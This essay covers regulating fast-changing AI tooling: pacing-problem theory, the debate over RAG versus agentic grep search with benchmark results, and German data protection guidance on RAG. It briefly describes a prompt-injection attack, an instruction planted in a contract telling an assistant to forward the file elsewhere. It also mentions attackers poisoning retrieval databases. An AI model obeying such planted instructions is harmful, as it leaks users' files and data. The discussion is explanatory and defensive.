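# Regulating Fast-Changing AI Techniques: Retrieval, Prompting and Tool Protocols

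## The software around AI models and the problem of regulating it in time

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Hardly anyone uses one by itself. Developers surround it with ordinary software, including standing instructions, search systems, connections to email and databases, and checks on inputs and outputs. The tooling layer is everything they add to make the model useful, and they rebuild large parts of it every few months.

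Rulemaking is slower, since a statute or technical standard usually takes years and official guidance is often not much quicker. All three now apply to the tooling layer, because that is where an assistant stores the documents it searches and gets permission to send an email. An authority can easily finish a rule about a technique just as developers stop using it. Whether slow institutions can govern a changing technology, and with what sort of rule, is an old question in law and technology, but this layer changes unusually fast.

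### From text to tool calls

Software first cuts a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model, a type of neural network called a transformer, passes those lists through many layers of arithmetic to produce a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is finished. The probabilities come from training. As Melanie Mitchell describes it in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the network receives a sequence of text with the last word missing and has to predict that word. After each round, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. A large model has billions of them, and training a leading model takes months and many millions of dollars. Talking to the model afterwards does not change its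 weights.

A model therefore works from what training left in its weights and the text it receives. That text has a maximum size, the context window, which developers count in tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had room for 2,048 tokens in 2020, perhaps three pages of English. Google's Gemini 1.5 accepted a million in 2024. Text outside the window has no effect on the answer. Even a chatbot's memory of what the user wrote a minute ago usually depends on software that sends the earlier conversation again with every new message.

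Since anything in the window can change the answer, developers can greatly change a model's behaviour without retraining it. They can write a prompt, which may contain many pages of instructions. They can add retrieval, where software finds relevant text in an outside source and pastes it into the window. They can also describe tools for the model to use. A model cannot send an email itself, but it can write a tool call, a short piece of text in an agreed format that names an email tool and gives the recipient and message. The surrounding program recognises the format, sends the email, and puts the result back into the window as text.

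### One request, four runs of the model

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to find the company's contract with a haulage firm and email a colleague, Priya, the last day for giving notice. The program assembles the first input from the developer's page of standing instructions, descriptions of three tools (search the files, open a file, send an email) and the employee's request. The model returns a call to the search tool. The program runs the search and adds the best matches to the model's context window, and on its second run the model returns a call to open one of them. The program then adds the contract, which includes a clause requiring ninety days' notice before 31 March 2027. On its third run, the model returns a call to the email tool with Priya's address and a two-line message giving the date, 31 December 2026. A cautious developer will have designed the program to stop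 here and show the employee the draft. The employee approves it, the program sends the email, and on its fourth run the model produces a sentence saying that the job is done.

A system that works through a task in several steps like this is called an agent, and the program that runs it is its scaffold. By next Monday the developer could replace the search method, cut the standing instructions to a paragraph, or switch to another company's model. The developer could also move the email tool to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data, and the employee might not notice any of these changes.

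A regulator might care about all of it. The search index may hold personal data. Someone may have planted an instruction in the contract telling the assistant to forward the file elsewhere, an attack known as prompt injection, and the approval step may be all that stops it. If Priya gets the wrong date, someone has to be held responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current protocols can establish that an agent was technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for the act. They are promoting their own legal architecture as the remedy, which gives them some reason to overstate the problem, but the distinction is sound. They also concede that their survey of governance tools "will have limited long-term application as new tools and processes come online".

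### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that should govern it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that this gap was widening because technologies were developing ever faster while legislation, regulation and court proceedings were, if anything, slowing down. He argued that this leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

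An American food law shows how a rule can become obsolete. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought carcinogens were rare, but later evidence suggested that at least half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the text, which it did not do until 1996. Scientific knowledge had changed rather than a product, but a rule about technology can become obsolete in the same way if it relies on an assumption of its time and only a very slow institution can change it. Courts can also be slow. In 2001 the appeals court in the Microsoft antitrust case was judging conduct that was six years old, and remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

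European digital law has more procedures for updating itself, though perhaps not enough. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, checked eight EU digital acts against fourteen criteria of adaptability. Where the acts schedule reviews, the cycle is typically three or five years, and under all eight only the European Commission can start a revision. The EU AI Act requires yearly reviews of its prohibited and high-risk lists, but Schrepel notes that the Commission remains free to propose nothing. The pacing problem affected the act even before it passed. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), observed that the Commission's 2021 proposal did not define general-purpose AI, and that legislators were still arguing over this omission in the last weeks of negotiation.

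The second difficulty would remain even if legislatures acted faster. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. He gave the example of the car, whose design anyone could have altered in 1908, when nobody could have predicted how it would affect city air. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason why control is difficult. By the time the harms are clear, there are people with an interest in the technology's continued use, and they obstruct efforts to control it.

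*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem. That seems wrong, because early in a technology's development, even a parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would not know which law to pass.

The dilemma is different for the tooling layer. Late changes are often easy, because a developer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon even when millions of people depend on the product. But regulators repeatedly start out knowing little, because experience with one technique's failures may not carry over to its successor. The exception to easy late change is an interface that many independent programs share, which can become hard to alter.

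Collingridge also proposed ways to deal with his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that the literature on responsible innovation mostly cites the dilemma itself. He advised keeping several technical options open, choosing paths that people can correct later, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Software ought to be a good place to try this advice.

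### Kinds of rule

Lawmakers might worry that the contract assistant keeps personal data after the company has deleted the original file. Retrieval systems often store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that software can search by meaning. A technique-specific rule could require companies to delete an embedding within thirty days of deleting the document. An engineer could follow that rule without a lawyer, but it would not cover an assistant that works without embeddings.

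A technology-neutral rule would require a company to be able to erase a person's data wherever it holds them, without naming a technique. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, Karanai Margan distinguishes outcome-based rules, which set a measurable result, from principle-based rules, which state a general quality and rely on firms to act in its spirit.

Voluntary guidance is an authority's published advice on how to meet a duty or reduce a risk. No one is fined just for ignoring it, but the guidance may indicate how the authority will interpret the binding law. Much of its appeal is that officials can revise it without going back to parliament.

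Technical standards are detailed specifications, such as a message format or a test procedure, that committees of mostly industry experts agree on. Companies can often choose whether to follow them, but a law can attach a benefit to doing so. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law behind it.

### The argument over technology neutrality

Technology neutrality has been a principle of EU law since the telecommunications reforms around 2000. Birnhack's *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* identifies flexibility, innovation and harmonisation as three possible justifications for it. A rule that does not name a product can cover later ones, gives incumbents no advantage, and is easier for countries with different industries to share.

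In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht describes how the drafters of the AI Act targeted the technical paradigm of the day, which then changed. They began with deployed systems, then added duties for general-purpose models above a threshold of training computation. Developers then started getting much of their improvement from computation used while the model answers. He thinks it would have been difficult to classify the leading models a year later under California's SB 1047, a bill with similar thresholds that the governor vetoed in 2024.

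The obvious drawback of technology-neutral rules is vagueness. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) explains that a company can easily follow a rule that requires a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will meet a performance standard, and that small companies suffer most from this. Some regulations therefore list examples of acceptable technologies, but such a list can become outdated like any technique-specific rule. A neutral statute leaves an agency, a court, a standards committee or the company itself to decide what its general words mean for a given technique, and the people who decide are often unelected. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that advocates of technology neutrality also use the term itself in several divergent senses.

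The other, more serious objection is that pure neutrality is largely a myth, as Birnhack concludes from his study of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. He looked for the technology its drafters had in mind and found the text more neutral than one might expect given its roots in the early 1970s, but still full of hidden assumptions. The erasure duty imagined above, for example, names no technique but assumes that personal data are stored as a record that a person can find and remove. This is true of a filing cabinet or a database, but much less true of a model's weights.

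Crootof and Ard give a starker example in *Structuring Techlaw*. Agreements of 1930 and 1936 required submarines, like surface warships, to secure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. A submarine had no room to take them aboard and could not safely escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, though it technically still binds the states that signed. The wording clearly covered submarines, but the rule failed because following it required a large ship.

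Some critics would give up on neutral drafting, at least as the default. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, notes that American copyright law has rested on technology-neutral default rules for four decades and has still needed countless revisions, with inconsistent results for technologies that do the same thing. He would have legislators write for the technologies they know and leave courts and agencies to decide about newcomers. (Copyright also has unusually determined lobbies, so the revisions may not all be the drafting's fault.)

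Lyria Bennett Moses puts less weight on drafting of any kind. She thinks that neutral wording may treat existing technologies properly but cannot handle a changing environment, and that adapting to change is a task for the legal system as a whole. Schrepel similarly proposes keeping principles in primary law and putting thresholds and methods in instruments that officials can change quickly.

The AI Act was meant to be technology-neutral, but CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, argues that some provisions risk locking in particular technological and business arrangements, because the chain of suppliers described in the act is simpler than the real one. The label "technology-neutral" is therefore a poor guide to how long a rule will last. It is more useful to find out which assumptions the rule depends on, and who can change the rule when they stop being true.

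### Why the layer might change so fast

The reasons for the turnover matter as much as its speed, because different reasons suggest that different rules will last. There are four plausible reasons, and more than one may apply.

A technique may exist only to work around a limit of the model. If the context window holds three pages, somebody has to choose which three pages of a contract to include, but that choice matters much less once the window holds the whole contract. If this hypothesis is right, use of a technique should decline soon after the limit is removed. Rules that name the technique would then become obsolete, while rules about the underlying danger would still apply.

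Alternatively, these techniques may turn over quickly because they are easy to replace, since changing a prompt or a search method requires no factory and no retraining. If that is the reason, turnover should continue even when models don't change, and it should be fastest in parts that few other programs depend on.

If one vendor controlled this software, changes would instead come abruptly, by announcement. A company that owns the interface through which outside developers use its model can withdraw that interface on a date it chooses, and whatever they built on it stops working. A regulator with power over that company could regulate the whole system through it.

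The fourth possible cause of turnover is developers adopting a shared standard. They abandon their private connectors to do so, which should cause a burst of change when the standard arrives. After that, change should slow because so many programs depend on the standard, and a rule attached to it might last. But if the standard's maintainers keep revising it, the regulator will again have to keep up with changes, now from one version to the next.

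### Invention is not adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt the assumption made so far, that the speed of invention is what matters. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard advanced AI as transformative, but they argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than capability will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had made the stronger claim that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. If that is right, regulators have more time than the pace of AI releases suggests, since a technique does little harm before people rely on it. Kapoor and colleagues still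 want institutions seriously reformed, and they ask how drug trials could be made faster.

The usual reply is that AI products are spreading at unprecedented speed. Emborg reports that Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT took two months. This can be true even if institutions change slowly, because opening a chatbot account is much easier than reorganising a hospital. Together, these observations suggest that regulators will face risks to individual users well before risks from deep institutional use.

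The tooling layer complicates the view that slow adoption gives regulators more time. A law firm may spend three years approving an assistant, but the vendor can then replace its search method in a routine update without any decision by the firm, so techniques can change quickly even in products that customers adopt slowly. Organisations that built their own systems may keep older techniques for longer. A company with a working contract search from 2024 has little reason to rebuild it just because developers elsewhere have moved on, so a rule written for that technique may still cover many systems years after it has gone out of fashion.

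## Retrieval-augmented generation and the move to agentic search

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means adding retrieved text to a model's input. Developers settled on a standard way of doing this around 2023. Within two years, the makers of some coding assistants had dropped that method, and people were announcing that RAG was dead. Whether they were right depends partly on what the term covers, which has changed since researchers coined it.

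### The 2020 system

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), most of them at Facebook AI Research, introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A model's weights contain many facts, but those facts are hard to inspect, or to correct when they go out of date. Lewis and colleagues therefore gave a model a second memory, an index of Wikipedia, that people could read and replace.

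They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network, the retriever, turned the passages and the incoming question into lists of numbers, or vectors, and ranked the passages by how well their vectors matched the question's. A second network, the generator, read the question together with a passage and produced an answer. The system combined the two like this:

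p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) × p(y|x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is one retrieved passage. The retriever assigns passage z the probability p(z|x) given the question, and p(y|x, z) is the probability that the generator produces answer y given the question and that passage. The sign Σ means adding up the products of these two probabilities over the retrieved passages, five or ten during training. The result only approximates p(y|x), the probability of the answer given the question, because the sum leaves out the rest of the 21 million passages.

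Suppose the retriever returns three passages with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The generator would write "1912" with probability 0.9 after reading the first, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after the third. The overall probability of "1912" is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70. A bad passage has little effect on the result as long as the retriever gives it a low probability.

Lewis and colleagues trained an existing retriever together with the generator, without labelling the right passage for each question. On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual questions, their best version gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a much larger model that relied on its weights alone. They also showed that replacing the index updated what the system could answer, with no retraining.

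### The pipeline that became standard

Most developers in 2023 were renting a model from a company such as OpenAI and could not train a retriever jointly with it, so they kept the name and the index but dropped the weighted sum. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pipeline in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*. Software divides the documents into chunks, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, and a database stores the vectors alongside the text. When a question arrives, the software embeds it in the same way, finds the most similar stored vectors and pastes the matching chunks into the model's context window, where the model reads them all at once. Without the weighted sum, misleading chunks go into the prompt in the same way as good ones.

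The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Real embeddings often have about a thousand numbers, but three are enough to show the method. In the earlier haulage contract example, suppose the request for the last day for giving notice is (3, 4, 0), the termination clause is (4, 3, 0) and the insurance clause is (0, 3, 4). Each vector has length 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5.

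- Request and termination clause: (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96
- Request and insurance clause: (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 12/25 = 0.48

The termination clause scores highest. Two vectors have a cosine of 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Doubling every number in a vector doesn't change its cosine with any other vector.

This calculation doesn't check whether a chunk answers the question. For example, the termination clause might state only that either party may give notice "as set out in Schedule 4", with the deadline, "ninety days before the renewal date", in Schedule 4 itself. The clause would score well, but the schedule, which doesn't contain the word "notice", might score badly and never reach the model. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues list similar failures for computer code, where fixed-size chunks can split a function in half or separate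 it from the surrounding code that explains it.

### What fits in the window

Small context windows made some kind of retrieval unavoidable. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 commonly offered 4,000 or 16,000 tokens and GPT-4 started with 8,000 or 32,000, while GPT-5.5 accepts up to 1.05 million.

A company with 1,000 documents of 2,000 tokens each has 2 million tokens of text. Splitting the text into 500-token chunks gives 4,000 chunks, and five of them use 2,500 tokens.

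| Text sent to the model | Tokens | 8,000-token window | 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chunks | 2,500 | Fits, with 5,500 left | Fits, with 997,500 left |
| Three whole documents | 6,000 | Fits, with 2,000 left | Fits, with 994,000 left |
| 400 whole documents | 800,000 | Does not fit | Fits, with 200,000 left |
| All 1,000 documents | 2,000,000 | Does not fit | Does not fit |

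The remaining space has to hold the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the answer. With the small window, the company could send at most three documents and would have to know which three. The large window holds almost half the collection, so a rough selection is good enough, but a person or a program still has to make it. An archive of 1,000 documents is also small, and a firm with 100,000 of them has 200 million tokens.

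Vendors also usually charge by the token. Filling the large window takes 400 times as much input as sending five chunks, and the company pays full price for that input again with every new question unless the vendor discounts repeated text.

### Letting the model search

In agentic search, the model decides step by step what to search for and what to open, without anyone having to prepare an index first. It uses ordinary tools to list files by name, open them and search their text. One search tool is grep, a command-line program decades older than language models, which prints every line that matches a pattern. In the haulage contract example, the model might search for "haulage", get too many results, try the firm's name, open the contract, find a reference to Schedule 4 and open that too.

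Large context windows also help with agentic search, since every search result and opened file takes up space. A model with an 8,000-token window could read only a few pages before running out of room.

In *Claude Code*, a May 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent of the same name, explained why his team chose agentic search. Very early versions indexed the user's code with off-the-shelf embeddings from Voyage, which "worked pretty well". The team then tried several other search tools, and he said agentic search outperformed all of them. Asked which benchmark showed this, he said the evidence was "mostly vibes", plus some internal tests.

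Cherny also gave two reasons that do not depend on a benchmark. Programmers keep changing their code, so an index goes out of date. The index also has to be stored somewhere, and a company may not want to leave a copy of its source code with a provider that could be hacked. He said agentic search avoids both problems but is slower and uses more tokens.

In a public reply that vadim-blog reproduces, Cherny described the abandoned design as "RAG + a local vector db". Keeping the database local removes only part of the security concern if an outside service computes the embeddings. A local index can also become stale. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* gives the example of an index that returns a function the team renamed two weeks earlier, with no sign that the result is out of date.

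Other developers reached the same view. jxnl.co's *Why I Stopped Using RAG for Coding Agents and You Should Too* (2025) reports that an engineer at Cline, another coding agent company, turned against embedding search after long experience optimising it. He argued that code is logical and structured, so an agent does better to explore it directly. Keyword search also works unusually well on code, because programmers must call a function by its exact name, while people writing contracts and emails are less consistent in their wording.

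### The dispute over whether RAG is dead

In early October 2025, *The RAG Obituary*, an essay by a builder of financial research platforms, extended the argument well beyond code. According to daily.dev's summary, the essay argued that context windows had grown from 4,000 tokens to more than 2 million, ending the shortage of space that had justified chunking. It also argued that agents with simple tools like grep could now read complete documents and follow their cross-references, and that chunking, embeddings and the extra models that re-rank search results had become a burden.

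A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that keyword search misses paraphrases. If a user asks about "revenue growth drivers" and the document contains "factors contributing to increased sales", grep finds nothing. A capable agent would presumably try "sales" next, but it has to guess the document's vocabulary and may not detect a wrong guess.

Husain and Clavié (2025) had already answered the slogan "RAG is dead" in July, in *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*. They concede that the simple version of 2023 "deserves the criticism", because compressing a whole document into a single vector loses too much information. But they argue that retrieval is still needed, because a model's weights stop changing when training ends and sending everything with every question is uneconomical even with a million-token window. In a June talk, published as hamel.dev's *I don't use RAG, I just retrieve documents* (2025),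 Clavié noted that even 10 million tokens is small compared with many companies' archives. He counts grep and web search as retrieval, and even pasting text into a prompt by hand as a form of RAG.

RAG can hardly become obsolete under a definition that wide, so some of this dispute is only about what the term means. The main disagreement is over whether developers should still build vector indexes. Husain and Clavié want better ones, while the obituary argues for mostly doing without them.

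Many of the participants have something to sell. Clavié builds widely used retrieval tools, and Husain uses the same pages to promote a course on evaluating AI. Zilliz, a vector database company, complained in *Why I'm Against Claude Code's Grep-Only Retrieval?* that grep uses too many tokens. Cursor sells a coding assistant with its own embedding search and keeps the index in a database from turbopuffer. A turbopuffer employee presented Cursor's favourable results in a talk at AI Engineer Europe 2026. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it sells tokens and agentic search uses a lot of them.

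### Agents with and without an index

Cursor's results are the best-known evidence for embeddings, which most of these studies call "semantic search". In *Improving agent with semantic search* (November 2025), Heule, Jia and Jain tested Cursor's agent with and without semantic search on codebase questions that had known answers. The agent had grep in both cases. Adding semantic search raised accuracy by 12.5% on average, and by 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model.

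The effect was much smaller among real users. In a randomised comparison, semantic search increased the share of the agent's code that stayed in the codebase by 0.3%, or by 2.6% in codebases of at least 1,000 files. Without it, dissatisfied follow-up requests rose by 2.2%. Heule and colleagues reasonably explain that many requests need no search, but this means the 12.5% figure applies to questions selected to need it. The gain was also modest when GitHub gave its Copilot agent semantic search in March 2026. *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks took 2% less time, with no change in quality.

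Neither company tested semantic search as a replacement for grep. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues at the consultancy PwC, 2026) compared the two on 116 questions about long chat histories, using ten pairings of a model with a scaffold. When search results went straight into the context window, grep scored higher in all ten pairings, by between 1.7 percentage points (two questions) and 23.3 points.

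The researchers then changed only how the model received the results, saving them in a file that it had to open. Vector search now won in five of the ten pairings. With grep, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex program fell from 93.1% to 55.2%. Changing the scaffold also had large effects. Claude Opus 4.6 with grep scored 93.1% in the researchers' own scaffold and 76.7% in Claude Code.

Even the clean sweep should be treated with caution. The researchers' scaffold starts by giving the model fifteen vector search results, so its grep runs were apparently not pure keyword search. In a second experiment, Claude Code with the same model and grep scored 94.0%, compared with 76.7% earlier, on what looks like the same full set of chats. Sen and colleagues also limit the finding to chat histories, where the answer is often a date or phrase that appears word for word.

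A larger test also favoured direct search. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires combining clues from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. With an embedding retriever, the model answered 69.0% correctly at a total cost of $1,440. With grep and other terminal tools instead, it reached 80.0% for $1,016.

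The terminal agent's advantage seems to have come mainly from what it could do after finding a document, such as checking an exact phrase or searching within the text for the next clue. Li and colleagues looked at the 176 questions that only the terminal agent got right, and in 142 of them the retriever had already found at least one of the necessary documents.

Searching with grep worked less well as irrelevant documents were added. On a sample of 100 questions, doubling the collection to 200,000 documents cut accuracy by 13.6 points and more than doubled the cost. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 of the runs hit the limit on tool use before finishing. Grep doesn't rank files by relevance, so a larger collection produces more false matches to read.

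Researchers responded by bringing the retriever back. In *Dr-DCI* (2026), a retriever pulls a limited set of documents into a workspace, and the agent uses its terminal tools only there. This scored 71.2% on the same 830 questions, 8.3 points higher than unrestricted terminal search, with fewer tool calls and at lower cost. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) lets the agent search the whole collection but uses relevance scores to decide where the search starts and which matches the model sees.

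Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues got a result that looks like the opposite of Li's. They asked four models 720 questions about 15 Python projects. An agent with a vector index answered 65.2% correctly. An agent that delegated grep-style exploration to a second agent, which searched in its own context window and returned a summary, answered 46.2% correctly. The agent with the index also cost less than half as much per correct answer.

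Much of that 19-point gap comes from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which did 49.6 points better with the index. The other three gained between 5.6 and 10.6 points. Delegation also caused problems, with 41.8% of that design's failures happening at the hand-off between the two agents, usually without any visible sign. The study is therefore good evidence against one popular way of organising agentic search, but weaker evidence against grep.

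These studies also disagree about the effect of size. Cursor saw the largest benefit from semantic search in large codebases, and Li's terminal agent did badly in a large collection. But in the study by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, the index's lead shrank as projects grew, although it was still 13.7 points in the largest. The studies compared different designs on different material, so it is reasonable to guess, but not yet established, that an index is the better choice for anything large.

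An index and an agent can also work together. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) reports a small experiment that separates what each contributes. Its agent, a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, had to find the files a programmer would need to change to fix a reported problem. One baseline put the full problem report through a semantic search tool as a single query, while the agent wrote about two short queries for the same tool. The agent's score, which combines how many of the right files it found with how many of its choices were right, was 2.2 points higher on one benchmark and 4.5 on another. It scored higher even though the researchers had used the correct answers to pick the best files from the baseline's top ten. Letting the agent continue for more turns improved its score again, with hardly any extra searches.

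### Sending everything

Hamilton and colleagues tested the other alternative to retrieval, putting the entire collection in the context window. They asked two small OpenAI models 162 questions about using three factory machines safely, with the machines' manuals, about 248,000 tokens, as the collection. The models answered 73.1% of the questions correctly with all the manuals in the window, compared with 65.4% using the 2023 kind of retrieval pipeline, which sent about 8,400 tokens per question.

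Sending the full manuals cost 26 times as much as retrieval, about 12 cents a question compared with half a cent. Response times did not differ significantly. The extra cost is trivial when a worker needs to know how to stop a robot arm that has caught someone's hand, but it matters to a small manufacturer that wants every worker to use the assistant daily. Hamilton and colleagues suggest using retrieval by default and sending the full text when a search looks unreliable or a question draws on several passages.

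*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) tested a system that answers from retrieved passages where it can and passes difficult questions to a model that reads the full text. On LongBench v2, a long-document benchmark, simple retrieval scored 41.2%, reading the full text scored 58.4%, and the combined system scored 56.9%. Only 18.2% of questions needed the full text, so the average cost per question fell from about 8.2 cents to 2.4 cents.

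Long context windows can also reduce accuracy, and spending more does not fix this. In the same study, accuracy on a lookup task dropped by 14 percentage points when the relevant item was in the middle of a 500,000-token input. Retrieval helped by moving the item to the front.

### Which parts developers replaced

The fixed sequence, in which software runs one search, pastes in the results and has the model answer from those alone, is the part of retrieval-augmented generation that has declined most. Even the agent that did well with a vector index in the study by Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues could search again and open files. Chunks, embeddings and vector databases have become optional. Claude Code works without them, while Cursor's documentation still describes semantic search and grep as tools to use together. GitHub added semantic search to Copilot almost a year after Cherny explained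 why Anthropic had dropped it.

Larger context windows have reduced the need to select a small amount of outside text for the model to read, but they haven't removed it, because archives are larger still, long inputs cost more, and models can miss what is in the middle. So the idea that a technique disappears once a model's limits recede only partly explains the move to agentic search. The ease of replacing search methods explains at least as much, since Anthropic's developers could try one after another without retraining anything.

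The label "RAG" no longer reliably indicates what a product does. This is a problem for anyone writing rules about "RAG systems", as Germany's data protection authorities have. Anthropic contrasts Claude Code with RAG-powered tools, while Husain's *Is RAG dead?* (2025), on hamel.dev, uses the same program as an example of retrieval that still works well. An official would learn more by asking whether a product keeps a second copy of the documents, how soon that copy reflects a correction or deletion, and which files the model can open.

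## Germany's data protection guidance on retrieval systems

On 17 October 2025, about two weeks after an article declared retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) dead, Germany's data protection authorities published eighteen pages of guidance on using it lawfully. Their definition of RAG is precise enough that readers can easily check how much of the advice applies to a system built differently.

Germany's independent federal and state data protection authorities work together in the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK). They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data (any information about an identifiable person). The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) is voluntary guidance. The press release, *Datenschutzkonferenz veröffentlicht Orientierungshilfe zu KI-Systemen mit Retrieval Augmented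 Generation (RAG)* (2025), describes its contents as legal and technical pointers. The authorities leave the assessment of each case to the controller, the GDPR's term for an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. But the same authorities also investigate complaints and impose fines, so a company that departs from the guidance should be ready to justify its decision.

The DSK's RAG guidance came five years and five months after Lewis and colleagues put their paper online in May 2020. Few companies had any use for RAG before chatbots became popular, though, so 2023 is a fairer starting point. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), the DSK's first AI guidance, dated the surge of interest in language models to that year. Counting from then, the RAG guidance took about two years, which is respectable for a committee of regulators. In the meantime, Anthropic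 had tried a vector index in Claude Code and dropped it.

### A definition with four parts

The DSK describes a RAG system as consisting essentially of a retriever, an embedding model, a vector database and a generative language model. It expressly excludes systems that fetch information through API queries (requests from one program to another) or from ordinary relational databases, on the grounds that embeddings and vector databases had become the technical basis of many RAG systems. The guidance's glossary defines the RAG "method" more broadly, as adding suitable information from other sources to a model's input, so an agent that searches with grep uses the RAG method but is not a RAG system.

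Other specialists define RAG differently. Kaufmann and Eisenmenger's *LLMs with retrieval-augmented generation* gives as a typical example a chatbot that connects to external databases through APIs, a kind of system the DSK left out. *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, by Bavaria's data protection commissioner for the public sector (BayLfD), also includes databases and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) among the possible sources, but then describes the usual vector pipeline.

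The DSK knew about agents, but its guidance mentions them only once, in footnote 9. The guidance acknowledges that vector search can miss related passages, like Schedule 4 in the haulage contract. The footnote adds that developers are trying to solve this with agent systems, which still use a retriever but may send it several queries in turn.

Unless it states otherwise, the guidance assumes that a company runs the whole system on its own premises. It also assumes that the documents supply all the facts and the model supplies only the language, though the DSK admits that current technology does not always achieve this ideal.

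### The findings under the GDPR

The DSK is most positive about accuracy, because a company can correct or delete a document much more easily than a fact in a model's weights. This benefit depends on preparing the documents well. Companies should check them regularly, remove headers and page numbers, and make each chunk a complete unit of meaning. If the documents are in German, they should choose an embedding model trained on German. A model may also answer from its training even when a document contradicts it, so the DSK suggests instructing it to answer only from the retrieved sources. The DSK is wary of web search because, in its view, companies normally cannot ensure that the data are correct, suitable and lawful to use.

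RAG improves transparency only for the model's input. A company can record which passages it sent to the model, but the record doesn't explain how the model turned them into an answer, and nobody can say exactly what an embedding's numbers mean.

A database is clearly better than a model for integrity and confidentiality. A company can restrict each employee's role to certain documents and parts of the database, but it has no such control over facts in the model's weights. The DSK therefore accepts that a RAG system may process even health data or criminal records, provided the company meets the other legal requirements and does not train the model on that data. It warns that attackers may plant false content in the database or work out whether it contains a particular person's data, but does not mention prompt injection.

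Purpose limitation restricts the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. Roles and separate databases help here too, but the DSK sees a new danger. A model given a document about someone may combine it with what it learned about that person in training, and the answer may not show this. The company must also check whether turning text into embeddings still serves the purpose it collected the data for.

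Data minimisation means using no more personal data than necessary. A company can choose which documents to index, and it can delete both the documents and their database entries when a retention period ends. These steps don't remove personal data from the model, but the DSK thinks that RAG makes smaller models practical, and that these may have memorised less personal data.

Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis, and the DSK points out that this includes creating and storing the embeddings. An unlawfully trained model remains unlawfully trained when it is used in a RAG system, and the DSK sets strict requirements for using it lawfully. For this, the DSK relies on Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body through which Europe's data protection authorities coordinate.

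RAG might still help a company that relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires weighing the company's interests against those of the people concerned. Measures that reduce the risk can tip the balance, but only if they go beyond what the law already requires. Being able to delete a document on request would presumably not count, since the company has to do that anyway.

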